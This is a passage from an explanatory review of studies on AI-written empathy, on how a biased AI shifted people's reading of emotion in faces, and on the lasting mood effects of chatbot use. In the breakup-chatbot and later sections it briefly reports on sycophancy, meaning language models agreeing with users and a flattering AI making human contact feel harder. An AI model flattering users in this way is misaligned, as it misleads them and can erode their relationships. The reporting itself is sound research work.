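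The onlookers read descriptions of good and bad experiences, each with one human and one AI reply. They rated how compassionate each reply was and chose the better one. In all four experiments, they rated the AI replies as more compassionate and preferred them, including when labels showed which replies came from AI. In the last experiment, part of the difference arose because the AI replies seemed more responsive, meaning they conveyed more understanding, validation and care.

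This result doesn't show that AI is better than a crisis line. The volunteers had trained to help people by telephone, where they can ask questions, hear the caller's voice and adjust their approach. Here they wrote one reply to a stranger's paragraph and got no feedback. The onlookers judged how compassionate the written replies seemed, and nobody in a crisis received any of them.

The study used only ten descriptions and five crisis responders, so the results may not apply to other responders or situations. Showing the two replies side by side may also have drawn attention to differences that a person reading just one reply would miss.

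### When people choose who replies

In real life, people usually decide whom to turn to before they get any support. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, gave participants this choice. In three of their four studies, people imagined themselves in situations such as arriving to visit their father and finding he had died in his sleep. For each situation, they chose between two correctly labelled decks of cards, "HUMAN" and "AI", and read a reply from the source they had picked.

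The table shows how often participants chose a person, and how much higher they rated the AI replies on a seven-point scale. The first study combined all ratings into one score. The others had separate ratings for the reply, such as "The response was empathetic", and for how the reader felt, such as "Reading this response makes me feel comforted".

| Study | Participants | Chose a person | AI lead: empathy of the reply | AI lead: feeling heard |
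|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | 57.1% | 0.89 (combined) | 0.89 (combined) |
| 2 | 196 | 57.8% | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 195 | 62.1% | 0.18 | 0.21 |

The preference for people was consistent but modest. Participants made up to 20 choices each, and some probably tried both decks out of curiosity. In the second study, participants differed about as much as they would by chance if everyone had the same 58% chance of choosing a person, so there was no sign of separate groups who favoured people or AI.

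The AI's lead was much smaller in the third study, which took its human replies from the research on crisis responders. Trained responders and the writers ranked as most compassionate had written them. In the first two studies, five undergraduate research assistants wrote all the human replies, 40 each, and some may have run out of new things to say. The situations also changed between studies, so better human writing may not be the only reason the gap narrowed. Still, the AI's lead over ordinary writers is larger than its lead over good ones.

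Participants also thought the AI had put more effort into its replies, by 0.61 points out of 5 in the first study and 0.78 in the second. Readers of the AI-labelled stories described earlier assumed that less effort had gone into them. A short, generic message of sympathy looks careless whoever sent it, but a story gives few clues about how long it took to write.

In the fourth study, 148 people described six situations from their own lives and chose whether a person or an AI should reply to each. They later received real replies to two of the situations, one where they had chosen a person and one where they had chosen an AI. Wenger and colleagues conclude from all their studies that people prefer to receive empathy from humans but rate AI empathy more highly when they choose it.

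People rated AI replies only when they had asked for them, so the higher ratings for AI could partly reflect which problems people brought to it. For example, someone might choose an AI for an embarrassing problem and a person for a bereavement.

#### Getting the source you didn't want

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), participants recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with a person or an AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other, regardless of their preference, and told them which it was. Each conversation was a five-minute text chat, rather than a single reply, with either another participant or an AI model (GPT-4o or Claude Opus 4.6). The main analysis covered 944 people who shared an experience.

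Only the people who had chosen an AI rated its support as better than a person's, so the AI's advantage in the studies by Wenger and colleagues may not extend to people who wanted a human reply. This also fits the experiment by Yin and colleagues, in which nobody had a choice and accurately labelled AI and human replies scored about the same. The average scores could easily be similar if some participants would have welcomed an AI and others wouldn't.

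Before the chats, participants expected a person to be more emotionally supportive than an AI (d = 0.43), but also more judgmental (d = 0.71). These two expectations best predicted which one they chose. An AI's reply may feel hollow to someone who wanted warmth from a person, even though the same words satisfy someone who chose an AI to avoid being judged.

Because the researchers assigned partners at random, the comparison between human and AI support is fair within each group. But they couldn't assign preferences, and people who choose an AI may differ in other ways, such as liking AI more or having had worse experiences of confiding in others. Offering everyone a choice would therefore not necessarily make AI support work better for those who now avoid it. Chatting with an AI did make people more willing to choose one next time, even if they had wanted a person.

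### What the 2026 review concludes

*AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026), a review of this research, reports that people rate AI-written language as more empathic than human-written language, but rate any text as less empathic when they think AI wrote it. They still prefer human empathy, even when they rate AI more highly or have to wait for a person. Shi and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found an AI advantage of d = 0.55 in short empathic replies.

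The review's four authors all worked on studies described in this section, so it is an expert summary, not an independent check. According to the APS Observer's *Teaching* column, it covers 23 studies, and in the most common design, onlookers rated replies to written descriptions of someone else's problem. Most of the evidence for the AI's advantage is therefore about how empathic a reply looks rather than how its recipient feels. The column adds that many of the studies were short, with little coverage of culture, loneliness or well-being.

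The studies also include few people in serious need. Festor and colleagues did not measure how much their participants needed empathy, and they suggest that patients in palliative care, for example, might be more reluctant to accept it from an AI.

The experiments above are also limited because the human replies came only from strangers, research assistants or crisis volunteers. Nobody received a reply from a friend, who might write a clumsier message than GPT-4 but would know the person's history and could call the next day.

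## How biased AI judgements change the way people read emotion in faces

People who repeatedly see an AI describe groups of faces as sad begin to see more sadness in such groups. There is no evidence that their own mood changes. In the main experiment, the share of "sad" answers rose by about 6 percentage points on average and by more than 11 by the end. Both the AI's answers and participants' belief that they came from an AI seem to have contributed.

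### The face-array task

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed 50 people sets of twelve faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. The faces came from a series of 50 pictures that changed gradually from fully sad (1) to fully happy (50).

Exactly half the sets were sad, because the researchers gave every set a mirror image. If one set included face 21, for example, its partner included face 30 (51 − 21). The researchers could therefore measure bias as the share of "sad" answers minus one half:

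Bias = (C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ) / n − 0.5

Here n is the number of answers, and each C is 1 for "sad" and 0 for "happy". The 50 people answered "sad" 53.1% of the time, a bias of 0.531 − 0.5 = 0.031. Most of this bias came from the first quarter of the task, when they answered "sad" 56.7% of the time.

Glickman and Sharot then trained a small image-classifying neural network on these people's 5,000 answers. When they tested it on 300 new sets of faces, half of them sad, it classified 65.3% as sad. Its bias was about five times as large as that of the people whose answers it was trained on.

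Finally, 50 new people judged 150 sets alone and then 300 more with the network. For each of the 300, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. The main measure was their first answer, which they could not have copied from the network.

| Stage | Answered "sad" | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Original 50 people | 53.1% | 0.031 |
| Network trained on their answers | 65.3% | 0.153 |
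| New group, working alone | 49.9% | −0.001 |
| New group with the network, average | 56.3% | 0.063 |
| New group with the network, last of six blocks | 61.4% | 0.114 |

The average rise of 6.4 points is a large effect (d = 0.84). The rate climbed gradually from 50.7% in the first block with the network. By the last block, people had moved about three quarters of the way from their own starting point to the network's 65.3%.

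Glickman and Sharot call this a feedback loop in which small errors snowball, but their experiment tested only one cycle. They did not train a second network on the new group's answers to see whether the bias kept growing. The new group had also lost its slight initial bias through practice before encountering the network, so its members acquired a bias rather than having an existing one amplified.

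### Why the network exaggerated a small bias

The network learned to predict people's answers, which were correct only 63% of the time. When the faces give little clue to the answer, the best prediction is always the more common answer.

Suppose the training labels are random, except that 53% of them are "sad". A network that always answers "sad" will match 53% of the labels, while a network that answers "sad" at random 53% of the time will match only 0.53² + 0.47² = 50.2%. Training for accuracy therefore favours the network that always answers "sad", which turns a 3-point bias in the labels into a 50-point bias in the network's answers.

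If the labels are accurate, the network can predict them from the faces, so favouring "sad" helps it little. Glickman and Sharot tested this by training the network on four sets of labels. The table gives bias in percentage points.

| Training labels | Labels correct | Bias in labels | Network correct | Bias of network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 100% | 0 | 96% | 1 |
| Correct labels, with 3% switched | 97% | 3 | 94% | 3 |
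| People's answers | 63% | 3 | 66% | 15 |
| Random labels, 53% "sad" | 50% | 3 | 50% | 50 |

The last three sets had the same bias, but the network amplified it only when the labels were noisy. People's answers fall between the two extremes, probably because they were more consistent for clearly sad or happy sets than for nearly balanced ones. If people call a certain kind of balanced set sad 53 times out of 100, a network that outputs only the more likely answer will label all such sets sad. If it instead output a 53% chance of "sad", it would not exaggerate the bias.

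The network was also slightly more accurate than the people who had trained it (66% compared with 63%). People therefore had some reason to learn from it, even though doing so made them more biased.

### Passing judgements from person to person

The researchers repeated the experiment with people in place of the network. Fifty people saw 100 of the original participants' answers and then judged ten new sets each. They answered "sad" 54.8% of the time, which was not reliably different from the original 53.1%. Another 50 people then saw this group's answers. Their share of "sad" answers hardly changed, from 50.6% when they worked alone to 51.5%.

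This shows that people did not amplify the bias as much as the network did. It doesn't show that people are unaffected by each other's biases, because the human answers were much less biased than the network's, so participants had less bias to learn from them. A fairer test of influence would use human answers that were "sad" 65% of the time.

There is some evidence that people can influence how others read emotion in faces. In *Prior Exposure to others Shapes Interpretations of Emotional Facial Expressions* (2026), people who had consistently seen others report more intense sadness later judged the emotion in sad faces, but not happy ones, to be more intense.

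### Separating the answers from the label

Two more groups of 50 were misled about the source of the answers they saw. One saw the network's answers but was told they came from another participant, and the other saw human answers but was told they came from an AI. With the two groups above, they cover every combination of actual and stated source.

| Actual source | Stated source | Rise in "sad" answers (points) | Changed answer after a disagreement |
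|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 6.4 | 32.7% |
| AI | Person | 3.9 | 16.8% |
| Person | AI | 2.5 | 31.8% |
| Person | Person | 0.9 | 11.3% |

Averaged across labels, the network's answers raised bias by about 3.5 points more than the human answers did, and the overall effect of the answers was significant (p = 0.002). The AI label raised bias by about 2.1 points more than the human label did. The label's overall effect was not significant, but the label did significantly affect how bias changed over time (p = 0.026). Among people who saw human answers labelled as AI, for example, the share of "sad" answers rose from 49.0% in the first block to 54.6% in the last.

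The AI label raised the rate at which people changed their answer after a disagreement by about 18 points, while the network's actual answers raised it by only 3. But the bias people carried into their next judgement depended more on the answers themselves than on the label.

In most experiments on stories and sympathetic messages, an AI label makes people respond less favourably. Here it made the answers more influential, perhaps because people expect a computer to be good at averaging twelve faces. But in *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, people making a diagnosis gave more weight to human advice than to equally valid AI advice.

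Attitudes to AI may matter as well. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* describes a test in which 295 people judged whether faces were real or AI-made, using guidance that was right only half the time. Among those who thought the guidance came from an AI, people with more positive attitudes to AI did worse.

### Perception, mood and awareness

Someone can learn that "sad" is often the right answer without becoming sadder, but mood and the reading of faces are linked. *Depressive Tendency Biases Ensemble Perception of Emotional Faces* reports that people with more depressive symptoms overestimated the negative emotion in a crowd of faces more than others did, at least when they saw the faces for two seconds. Researchers would need to add mood ratings before and after the face task to find out whether a biased AI also affects mood.

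People may not realise how much a biased system has influenced them. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots were moving right. They worked with three algorithms: one accurate, one noisy and one that overestimated the percentage by 25 points on average. The biased algorithm raised people's average overestimate from 0.6 points to 2.7, while the accurate one cut their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5.

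These two effects were about equal in size relative to their starting points, but people thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more. The result also shows that learning from an accurate AI can improve judgement.

### After the AI is switched off

People in the face experiment saw the network's answers throughout, so it can't show whether the bias lasts once the answers are gone. The best evidence on this comes from a simulated medical task in which Vicente Holgado and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people who had worked with a biased AI would repeat its errors without it. Newer experiments confirm that they do.

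In the last of three experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), 243 people classified pictures of tissue by whether dark or light cells were more common, with help from a simulated AI. The AI was always wrong about samples with 60% dark cells and right about the rest. Some people first read a warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. After 60 samples, the researchers switched the AI off and people classified 25 more alone. The table shows how often they misclassified samples with 60% dark cells.

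| Group | First 60 samples | Last 25 samples, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| AI, with warning | 32% | 15% |
| No AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

When people were given no warning, the AI added 31 percentage points of error while it was on, and 18 of those points remained after it was turned off. People who had used the AI were also more likely to apply its bias to new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells.

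Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced the bias people inherited, because the warned group did not differ significantly from the group without AI once everyone was working alone. But it did not differ significantly from the unwarned group either, so this experiment is weak evidence that the warning helped. Their second experiment, with 198 people, is stronger evidence, since those who read the warning made fewer errors overall (p = 0.005).

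The task took about 13 minutes, so the results show only that the bias lasted for minutes. Judging the colour of cells is also very different from judging emotion, and people might unlearn a bias about faces faster because they see real faces every day.

### Emotion-recognition software

Other studies have found that software can influence how people read emotion, although none repeats the face-array experiment. In *The Anchoring Effect, Algorithmic Fairness, and the Limits of Information Transparency* (Rhue, 2024), people labelled emotions in faces while seeing scores from commercial emotion-recognition systems. They tended to rely on the scores, but less when the emotion was easy to recognise. Telling them how fair the systems were did not lead them to selectively ignore the scores where the systems were unreliable.

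In *Unconscious Other's Impression Changer*, viewers watched videos alongside software that estimated the emotions of the people on screen. When the researchers made the estimates more positive or negative than usual, viewers' impressions of those people's emotions, words and actions shifted in the same direction.

In both studies, people could see the software's estimate while making their judgement, so they may have adjusted their answer towards it without learning a lasting habit. The face-array experiment is stronger evidence of learning because people answered before they saw the network's judgement.

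### Would a chatbot or image generator have the same effect?

The network in the face experiment gave one-word judgements and did not generate text or pictures. No published version of the task appears to use a language model, but language models are consistent and can be biased, which are two of the features that made the network influential.

*Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's valence ratings of pictures correlated strongly with people's (0.89) but varied less from one response to the next. In *Comparing ChatGPT and human ratings of affective images* (2026), ChatGPT rated pictures as less positive and less arousing than people did. People who often ask a chatbot about the mood of photographs might gradually adopt this bias, but nobody seems to have tested this.

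*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that people labelling subjective texts agreed with GPT-4 much more often after seeing its suggested labels. All five labellers were also more likely to agree with each other when the suggestions were already filled in.

Glickman and Sharot also tested an image generator, though on stereotypes rather than emotion. They asked Stable Diffusion for pictures of financial managers, and 85% of the results showed White men. Fifty people chose which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager, before and after viewing these pictures. They chose White men 32.4% of the time before and 38.2% after. Among 50 others who viewed abstract patterns instead, the share fell slightly, from 28.4% to 27.3% (d = 0.46 for the difference in change). Generated pictures can therefore affect people's later judgements even when no AI judgement accompanies them, at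 least within a single session.

Simulated language models have also influenced social judgements in experiments. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), 528 people choosing job candidates followed the biases in the recommendations they received. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, a simulated generative AI changed people's existing gender stereotypes in a direction that depended on the AI's bias.

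The closest test to reading emotion is *I followed what felt right, not what I was told* (2026), in which people talked with an AI coach about social scenes that included subtle slights against disabled people, and judged how the disabled character would feel. Dialogue with the coach changed their judgements more than reading did. But biased coaching sometimes made people more aware of the harm, the opposite of what happened with the faces. Bias may be easier to notice and reject when it is spelled out in sentences than when it is spread across 300 one-word answers.

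## How long the effects last

People often feel a little better right after talking with a chatbot, but weeks of such conversations have changed their general mood and mental health very little. The clearest sign of a benefit that lasts beyond the conversation comes from a chatbot built to ease one specific kind of distress, and more than half of that chatbot's advantage was gone after about five weeks. Nobody appears to have measured how single pictures, songs, stories or news items affect people's feelings beyond the day they saw or heard them.

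### Pictures and texts

Participants in picture experiments usually give a rating within seconds, and those in reading experiments give one as soon as they finish the text. No published experiment seems to have measured people's mood the day after they saw an AI-made picture or read an AI-made story. Most people would probably report no difference by then, because a day's events affect mood far more than one picture does. But a disturbing image could come back to someone at night, and a rating given seconds after seeing it can't detect that.

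An effect can also weaken with repetition, which is called habituation. This differs from how long a feeling persists, since a joke may keep someone cheerful for an hour but fall flat at the third telling. In the earlier experiment with twelve repeated viewings, photographs lost some of their effect within one session. Nobody seems to have tested whether AI pictures lose their effect faster than photographs.

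Nearly all the longer evidence is about chatbots, which people have a reason to use again and again.

### Four weeks with a warmer or colder chatbot

The most detailed study is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). In spring 2025, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk with an AI model, Llama 3.1, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied how "relationship-seeking" the model was. The warmer versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and expressed interest in a bond with the user, while the colder ones were formal and distant.

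The researchers controlled how warm the model was with a steering vector, a set of numbers that they added to the model's internal activity as it wrote. Adding the vector made the model warmer and subtracting it made the model colder, and they used different multiples to create five versions. Users find this harder to override than a written instruction, so a cold version would stay cold even if someone asked it to act like a close friend.

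The researchers randomly assigned each person to one version. They also assigned half to discuss personal matters, such as health, careers and relationships, and half to debate British policy. In a separate study, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered more questions about a month later.

People who discussed personal matters rated their mood just before and just after each conversation. Adjusted for their earlier mood, their ratings were 2.53 points out of 100 higher after talking with the warmer versions than with the colder ones (95% confidence interval 1.37 to 3.69). That would be about 0.2 points on the nine-point manikin scale. Both groups talked with an AI, so the figure doesn't show how much either kind of conversation improved mood compared with no conversation.

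#### How fast the mood benefit shrank

Mood after a conversation fell by 0.12 points per session with the warmer versions and by 0.04 points with the colder ones. The gap between them therefore narrowed by about 0.08 points each time. If the average gap of 2.53 applies to the middle of the 20 sessions, then

gap at session 1 = 2.53 + 9.5 × 0.08 ≈ 3.3

gap at session 20 = 2.53 − 9.5 × 0.08 ≈ 1.8.

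The warmer versions lost nearly half their advantage in a month. If the decline continued at that rate, the gap would close at about the 42nd session, or after a little over eight weeks of weekday conversations. But the study can't show whether the decline would continue that way or level off.

Opinions of the chatbot changed faster than mood. Participants rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones after the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging after the twentieth. About half of this change came from people tiring of the warmer versions, and half from people growing to like the colder ones. A company that compared the two after a single conversation would overestimate how much more people would enjoy the warmer one a month later.

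#### Sadness when the conversations end

Every Friday, participants rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. Those who used the warmer versions of the AI rated their sadness about 6 points higher out of 100. Across all versions, sadness rose by about 1.9 points a week, while participants' sense that the AI understood them fell by 1.7 points a week.

Kirk and colleagues describe this as a split between "liking" and "wanting", which researchers also study in addiction. They classified 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. They estimate that giving 23 people a warmer version instead of a colder one would add one person to this group.

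Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access to the AI. Part of the trend may therefore be the sadness people can feel when any pleasant routine ends, which would be less worrying. A comparison group that spent the month texting a person or doing a daily crossword would have shown how much of the sadness was specific to AI.

### Emotional health after a month

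Before and after the four weeks, participants answered standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general well-being. Kirk and colleagues combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health. The warmer and colder versions had the same effect on emotional health, with a difference of 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). The study was large enough to rule out all but a tiny difference in either direction. The two versions' effects on social health didn't differ significantly either.

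People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.11). The researchers assigned topics at random, so the comparison is fair, but it can't show whether the personal conversations did harm or the policy debates did good.

A month of personal conversations left people no better or worse off than a single conversation (a difference of 0.01 standard deviations, −0.04 to 0.07), while a month of political debate left them slightly better off. The researchers conclude that the personal conversations may have been a missed opportunity rather than a direct harm.

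This second comparison is weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them. Both samples came from the same pool of volunteers, and the analysis adjusted for their starting scores, but the two groups could still have differed in other ways. The month-long study also gave people a paid task every weekday. If that routine improved everyone's emotional health a little, the personal conversations might have cancelled the benefit and so been mildly harmful.

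### One conversation, weeks later

*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, 2026) provides the strongest evidence of a lasting effect. The researchers randomly assigned 254 American and British adults who had been through a breakup either to talk once with a chatbot called *overit* or only to fill in surveys. On average, the breakup had happened 18 months earlier, so most participants were not newly heartbroken.

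The chatbot did more than sympathise. In a conversation of about 20 minutes, it used a method called cognitive reappraisal, which helps people find and test a painful interpretation of events:

1. It asked what had happened and how the person felt.
2. It looked for a limiting belief, such as "I'm not good enough", and asked about the evidence for and against it.
3. It used "what if" questions to suggest other explanations.
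4. It asked what now seemed different and brought the conversation to a close.

A second call to the same AI model checked the conversation's progress after each message. The chatbot could move to the third step only after this check found a limiting belief. The researchers separated checking from chatting because language models tend to agree with users, and a chatbot that agrees with "I'm not good enough" would make matters worse.

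The table shows how far scores on a 16-item questionnaire about breakup distress fell from their starting average of about 36.

| Time after the conversation | People | Fall with chatbot | Fall with surveys only | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 171 | 9.23 | 3.68 | 0.70 |
| About 36 days | 173 | 9.84 | 7.26 | 0.26 |

The chatbot's advantage shrank from 5.55 points to 2.58. The people who had used it did not get worse, but the others kept recovering and partly caught up. Menzel and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have sped up recovery without changing how much people eventually recovered.

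The one-month result is less certain than the seven-day one. For the 173 people who responded, the 95% confidence interval for d runs from about −0.04 to 0.56, which just includes zero. The researchers' main model, which also used the scores of people who missed a survey, gives an advantage of 2.92 points (0.53 to 5.31). They had not planned the one-month survey in advance and sent it only to the 203 people who had finished everything on the first day.

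Dropouts could have made the chatbot look better than it was. A third of participants didn't complete the seven-day survey, and 27 of the 121 people assigned to the chatbot didn't finish the first day. Similar numbers left both groups, but some people may have left the chatbot group because the chatbot upset them, and the other group just because they were bored.

#### The importance of the comparison group

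People in the survey-only group didn't talk to anyone, reflect on their breakup at length, or see the personal "breakup recovery score" that the app showed chatbot users. The benefit could therefore have come from reappraisal, from having 20 minutes to tell the story, or from expecting the app to work.

Two larger studies compared different kinds of AI conversation and found no lasting difference between them. In Kirk and colleagues' single-conversation study, people's emotional health a month later was the same whichever version or topic they had been given.

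The other study, *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), had 2,302 British participants. Some spent 20 minutes asking GPT-4o for advice about their health, career or relationships, while others had a casual conversation with it. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, participants rated their well-being straight afterwards and again two weeks later. Of those who got advice, 75% said they had followed it, but at the second rating their well-being was no better than that of people who had just chatted.

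The breakup chatbot may have done better because it focused on one problem. A changed belief about why a relationship ended can outlast the conversation, and a questionnaire about breakup distress is more likely to detect that change than one about life in general. But the breakup trial also had the easiest comparison group to beat. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare *overit* with a chatbot that only listened.

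A single session rarely has lasting effects. Menzel and colleagues cite a study of 12 single-session digital treatments for depression. Nearly all brought immediate improvement, but only two still had an effect after four weeks.

### Using a chatbot for weeks

#### A well-being app for students

Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested an app called Flourish with 486 students at three American colleges. For six weeks, half had the app and half were on a waiting list. The app's chatbot asked about users' emotions, talked with them and suggested activities, such as writing in a journal, complimenting someone or walking in nature.

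By the sixth week, students with the app reported more positive feelings than the others (d = 0.33). They had become slightly calmer, and their general contentment had not fallen, while the other group's fell slightly. The app had no significant effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress.

The positive results are fragile. The main analysis tested whether the groups changed differently over time on 11 outcomes, and the smallest p-value was 0.013. None would pass a strict correction for 11 tests, which requires a p-value below about 0.0045. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and a third advises it and owns shares in it.

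Even if the benefit is real, it may not come from talking with an AI. A student who takes a walk or thanks a friend might feel calmer no matter who suggested it. The study also stopped measuring feelings while students still had the app, so it can't show whether the calm would last without the app.

The same problem affects the trial of Therabot, a chatbot for people with depression, anxiety or eating disorders. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbot effectively treats depression, anxiety, eating disorders* reports that symptoms improved, and that the researchers measured them after four and eight weeks. But participants could use Therabot throughout the eight weeks, so the second measurement did not test whether the improvement would last after they stopped using it.

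#### Replika and word games

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), 183 people spent at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games as a comparison. Overall, the chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness or on how people felt about their social lives.

People who saw Replika as more humanlike also said it had a greater effect on their relationships. This link doesn't show that seeing it as humanlike caused the effect, and the score measured the size of the effect, not whether people thought it was good or bad. The researchers contacted participants again four weeks later, but only to find out whether they were still using the chatbot or playing the games.

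#### Twenty-eight days of ChatGPT

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to chat by text, with a neutral voice or with an expressive voice, and on personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, but not mood after each conversation.

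The first version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (March 2025) reported that people who used voice were slightly less lonely than those who used text, and that personal topics made people slightly lonelier. The updated abstract reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions, so the earlier differences are not reliable findings.

Both versions report that people who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes. The researchers didn't assign the amount of use, so loneliness may have led people to talk with ChatGPT for longer. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole study, but no group went without ChatGPT, so the change could have had other causes, such as the time of year.

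#### Two chatbots for stress

One small study seems to contradict the finding that mood benefits shrink. In *MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026), 60 adults talked with one of two chatbots about a recent stressful event every other day for four weeks. One remembered previous conversations. The other also received data on sleep, heart rate and activity from a ring its users wore.

At the start of the study, a conversation with the first chatbot raised valence (how pleasant people felt) by about 0.8 points on the nine-point manikin scale, and a conversation with the second raised it by about 0.5. The difference between the chatbots was not significant. The gain grew slightly with each later session.

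But the lift grew because people started later conversations in a slightly worse mood, not because they left them happier. On a scale from 0 to 1, mood before a conversation with the first chatbot fell by 0.0070 per session, while the lift grew by 0.0074. Mood afterwards therefore barely changed, rising by 0.0004 per session.

Participants also gave their first rating just after recalling and writing about something stressful, so some of the improvement may have been recovery from that, which might have happened without a chatbot. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, and it did not randomly assign people to the two chatbots.

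Over the four weeks, average stress fell from 23.9 to 20.5 out of 40 among people with the ring and from 22.4 to 21.6 among the others. The two groups' rates of change did not differ significantly.

### Why repeated lifts may not add up

A chatbot can improve someone's mood every day for a month without making them happier at the end of it. Suppose each conversation raises mood by 3 points out of 100, and the increase halves every hour. After five hours, less than 0.1 points remain, so the next day's conversation starts from the same mood as before. Averaged over 16 waking hours, the increase is less than 0.3 points. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the effect size (d) is about 0.01, and even the study by Kirk and colleagues would almost certainly fail to detect it.

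The questionnaires also cover different periods. A mood rating measures how someone feels at that moment, while the stress questionnaire in the ring study normally covers the past month. Someone who remains in a job they hate can feel better after talking about it but still report a stressful month.

A benefit can last only if the conversation changes something that remains afterward. The breakup chatbot was designed to change a belief, and the student app was designed to get people to do things with others. A warm conversation that changes neither beliefs nor behavior may be pleasant but have no further effect.

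### What chatbot use replaces

Time with a chatbot may also replace something that would have been better for the user. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and used software to block access.

People who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely than those who did not (by 0.10 standard deviations) and saw more people in person. Their emotional state did not change significantly. Two weeks after the ban ended, they were still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. Most had used ChatGPT mainly for work and other practical tasks, so the result applies to AI use in general rather than to emotional conversations. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally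 have asked an AI.

The later result is somewhat uncertain because 76% of the two-week group answered the final survey, compared with 66% of the one-day group. Participants also knew how long they had given up AI, and those who expected to become more sociable may have made more effort to see people.

The main trial in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) assigned 1,400 American adults to a flattering, challenging or neutral AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. The flattering AI made dealing with people seem harder and less rewarding, which could matter more in the long run than a brief lift in mood.

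The longest study was not an experiment. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, and surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. Those who were still heavily involved with chatbots had lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with people in person, according to the researchers' model.

The study measured later chatbot use, time with people and well-being in the same survey, so it can't show which came first. Someone who becomes depressed may see friends less and turn to a chatbot as a result. Chatbot use at the start did not directly predict well-being a year later.

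### Comparisons with people

Only one of these trials gave people a human partner for weeks. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), 296 first-semester university students each spent two weeks texting another new student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend", or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot was no more effective than the journal. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* puts the reduction at around 9%.

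The table shows what each of the main randomised trials compared AI use with, and when it last measured mood, loneliness or well-being.

| Trial | Comparison | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues, one month | Other versions and topics | Last day of use |
| Kirk and colleagues, one conversation | Other versions and topics | About a month later |
| *People readily follow personal advice from AI* | Casual conversation with AI | Two weeks later |
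| Menzel and colleagues | Surveys only | About 36 days later |
| Cachia and colleagues | Waiting list | Week 6, during use |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Word games | Last day of use |
| Fang and colleagues | Other versions and topics | End of the four weeks |
| Zhao and colleagues | One day without AI | Two weeks after the ban |
| UBC | A fellow student or a journal | End of the two weeks |

None of the trials compared AI-made material with human-made material of the same kind over several weeks. Shi and colleagues used live human partners, but only for single five-minute chats. Their month-long study, which also had 981 participants using ChatGPT, measured whether people came to prefer AI to humans but did not measure their mood. Preferences shifted towards AI only among people who had personal conversations with it.

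The students' result doesn't show that people write more comforting messages than chatbots do. A fellow student has news of their own, may need support in return and could become a friend. Knowing that a real person was replying might also have helped, regardless of what the messages said. Researchers could separate these causes by varying both who the partner was and who students thought it was, as the experiments with single replies did. But this would mean letting some lonely students believe for two weeks that a chatbot was a new friend.
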